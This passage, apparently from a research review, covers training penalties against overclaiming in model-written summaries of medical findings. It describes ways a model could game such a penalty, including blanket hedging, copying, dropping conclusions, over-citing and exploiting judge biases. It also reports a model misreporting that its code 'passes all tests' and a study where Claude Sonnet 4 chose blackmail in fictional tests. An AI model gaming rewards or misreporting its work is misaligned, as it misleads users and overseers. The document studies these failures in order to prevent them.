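| Reward for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 3.00 |
| Reward with the gate | 75.1% | 4.7% | 4.40 |

The gate did not reduce accuracy. When Chen and colleagues removed it but kept a smaller bonus for faithful claims, the share of unsupported claims rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. The model's claims also matched those that doctors thought an answer should include better with the gate (82.6 out of 100) than with a reward for correct answers alone (58.7), so the model didn't pass the gate by saying less.

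This is the best evidence so far that a training penalty can reduce overclaiming, but it covers only part of scope distortion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an entailment check can miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats. The check also accepts any claim that is weaker than its source, so b is zero within the gate.

### How a model could game the penalty

The easiest trick is to hedge everything, and the matching score penalizes this less than it appears to. Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score when wording is unrelated to confidence, which is correct for a model that always sounds certain. But if a model always says "possibly" and readers take this to mean 50%, it scores 0.75, because the distance between 0.5 and the model's confidence is 0.25 when averaged evenly over all levels of confidence. The trained models scored about the same. Their hedges varied, so they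 weren't using this trick, but the score alone wouldn't have revealed that. Researchers should also report how often a model uses each hedge.

Hedges help people only if they are in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI system's errors when it didn't hedge. When the researchers placed hedges only on errors, this fell to 34%, with no significant effect on correct statements. When the system placed its own hedges, 13 of 42 were on correct statements, and the hedges had no significant benefit.

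A model can also score well by copying, because a sentence lifted from the abstract is exactly as strong as its source. But copying repeats any overstatement in the abstract, and the result may be useless to someone who asked for plain language. Penalizing word overlap would push the model to paraphrase, and hedges tend to disappear in paraphrases. It would be safer to have readers, or a model standing in for them, answer questions about the finding from the summary alone, as Band and colleagues do with forecasts.

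A model can also drop the conclusion and report only safe details, such as the number of patients. Penalizing omissions prevents this only if someone has listed the findings that the summary should include. Chen and colleagues guard against the extreme case by penalizing responses that make no claims. They also had to discourage the opposite strategy, in which the model retrieves many passages and cites several for each claim in case one supports it, so they added a small penalty for each search.

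Finally, a model can learn its judge's errors. If the judge marks answers down for hedging, training will remove the hedges even when the written criteria require caution. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including a bias towards assertive answers, and found that even strong judges and reward models were highly susceptible to several of them. Better judges reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

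Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when their mistakes are identical. Judges that all penalize hedges are closer to the second case, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that shared errors mattered more than the number of judges.

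Correcting the reward model directly is more promising. Fein and colleagues compared reward models' internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the activity differed, and removed it. Afterwards, each model still preferred direct wording for questions it could judge correctly, but preferred hedged wording for those it got wrong. The same technique might work for narrow scope, though nobody seems to have tried it. Developers should also test the trained model with a judge that wasn't used in training. Chen and colleagues did this, and had doctors check the judge.

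### Whether the training would carry over

A penalty that stops a model from broadening claims in summaries of medical papers might not stop it from overstating other things. The model might still tell a user that a diet "works", or report that its code "passes all tests" after running half of them. None of these experiments trained a model on the scope of summaries and then tested other kinds of statement.

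The closest evidence concerns a much more serious fault. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from choosing unethical actions, such as blackmail, in fictional tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests, which reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

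Kutasov and colleagues then trained on examples in which a user, not the AI, faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These examples matched the improvement from the best test-like examples with 28 times less data, and the model also did better on a separate, broader audit. Training on test-like cases had improved the test score without improving results on such audits, which leaves the developer with a test that no longer detects the problem.

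A penalty on summaries could fail in the same way. If the penalty depends on verb tense, the model may learn only to write "reduced" in summaries. As in the advice examples, a developer could train the model to help a press officer who wants to drop "in mice" from a headline, and to explain what readers would wrongly conclude without those words. The developer could then test the model on tasks outside the training data, such as answering health questions or reporting on its own work.

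The analogy is limited because blackmail involves a conflict between goals, while dropping "some" from a claim may be no more than a habit of style. Kutasov and colleagues think that training directly on the problem is sensible for some narrow faults, such as vulnerability to a particular jailbreak. If broad claims are a narrow fault, penalizing them in summaries could fix most of the problem. If they come from a general tendency to write what raters like, the model will need to learn why scope matters.

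Other results suggest that what a model has already learned affects how far training generalizes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles before giving them identical further training, and the models could end up with different values. Liu and colleagues' training on trivia also improved how models expressed confidence in maths problems, while Eikema and colleagues' method helped mainly with questions like those in its training data. Training on one task can therefore carry over to others, but developers have to test for this each time.
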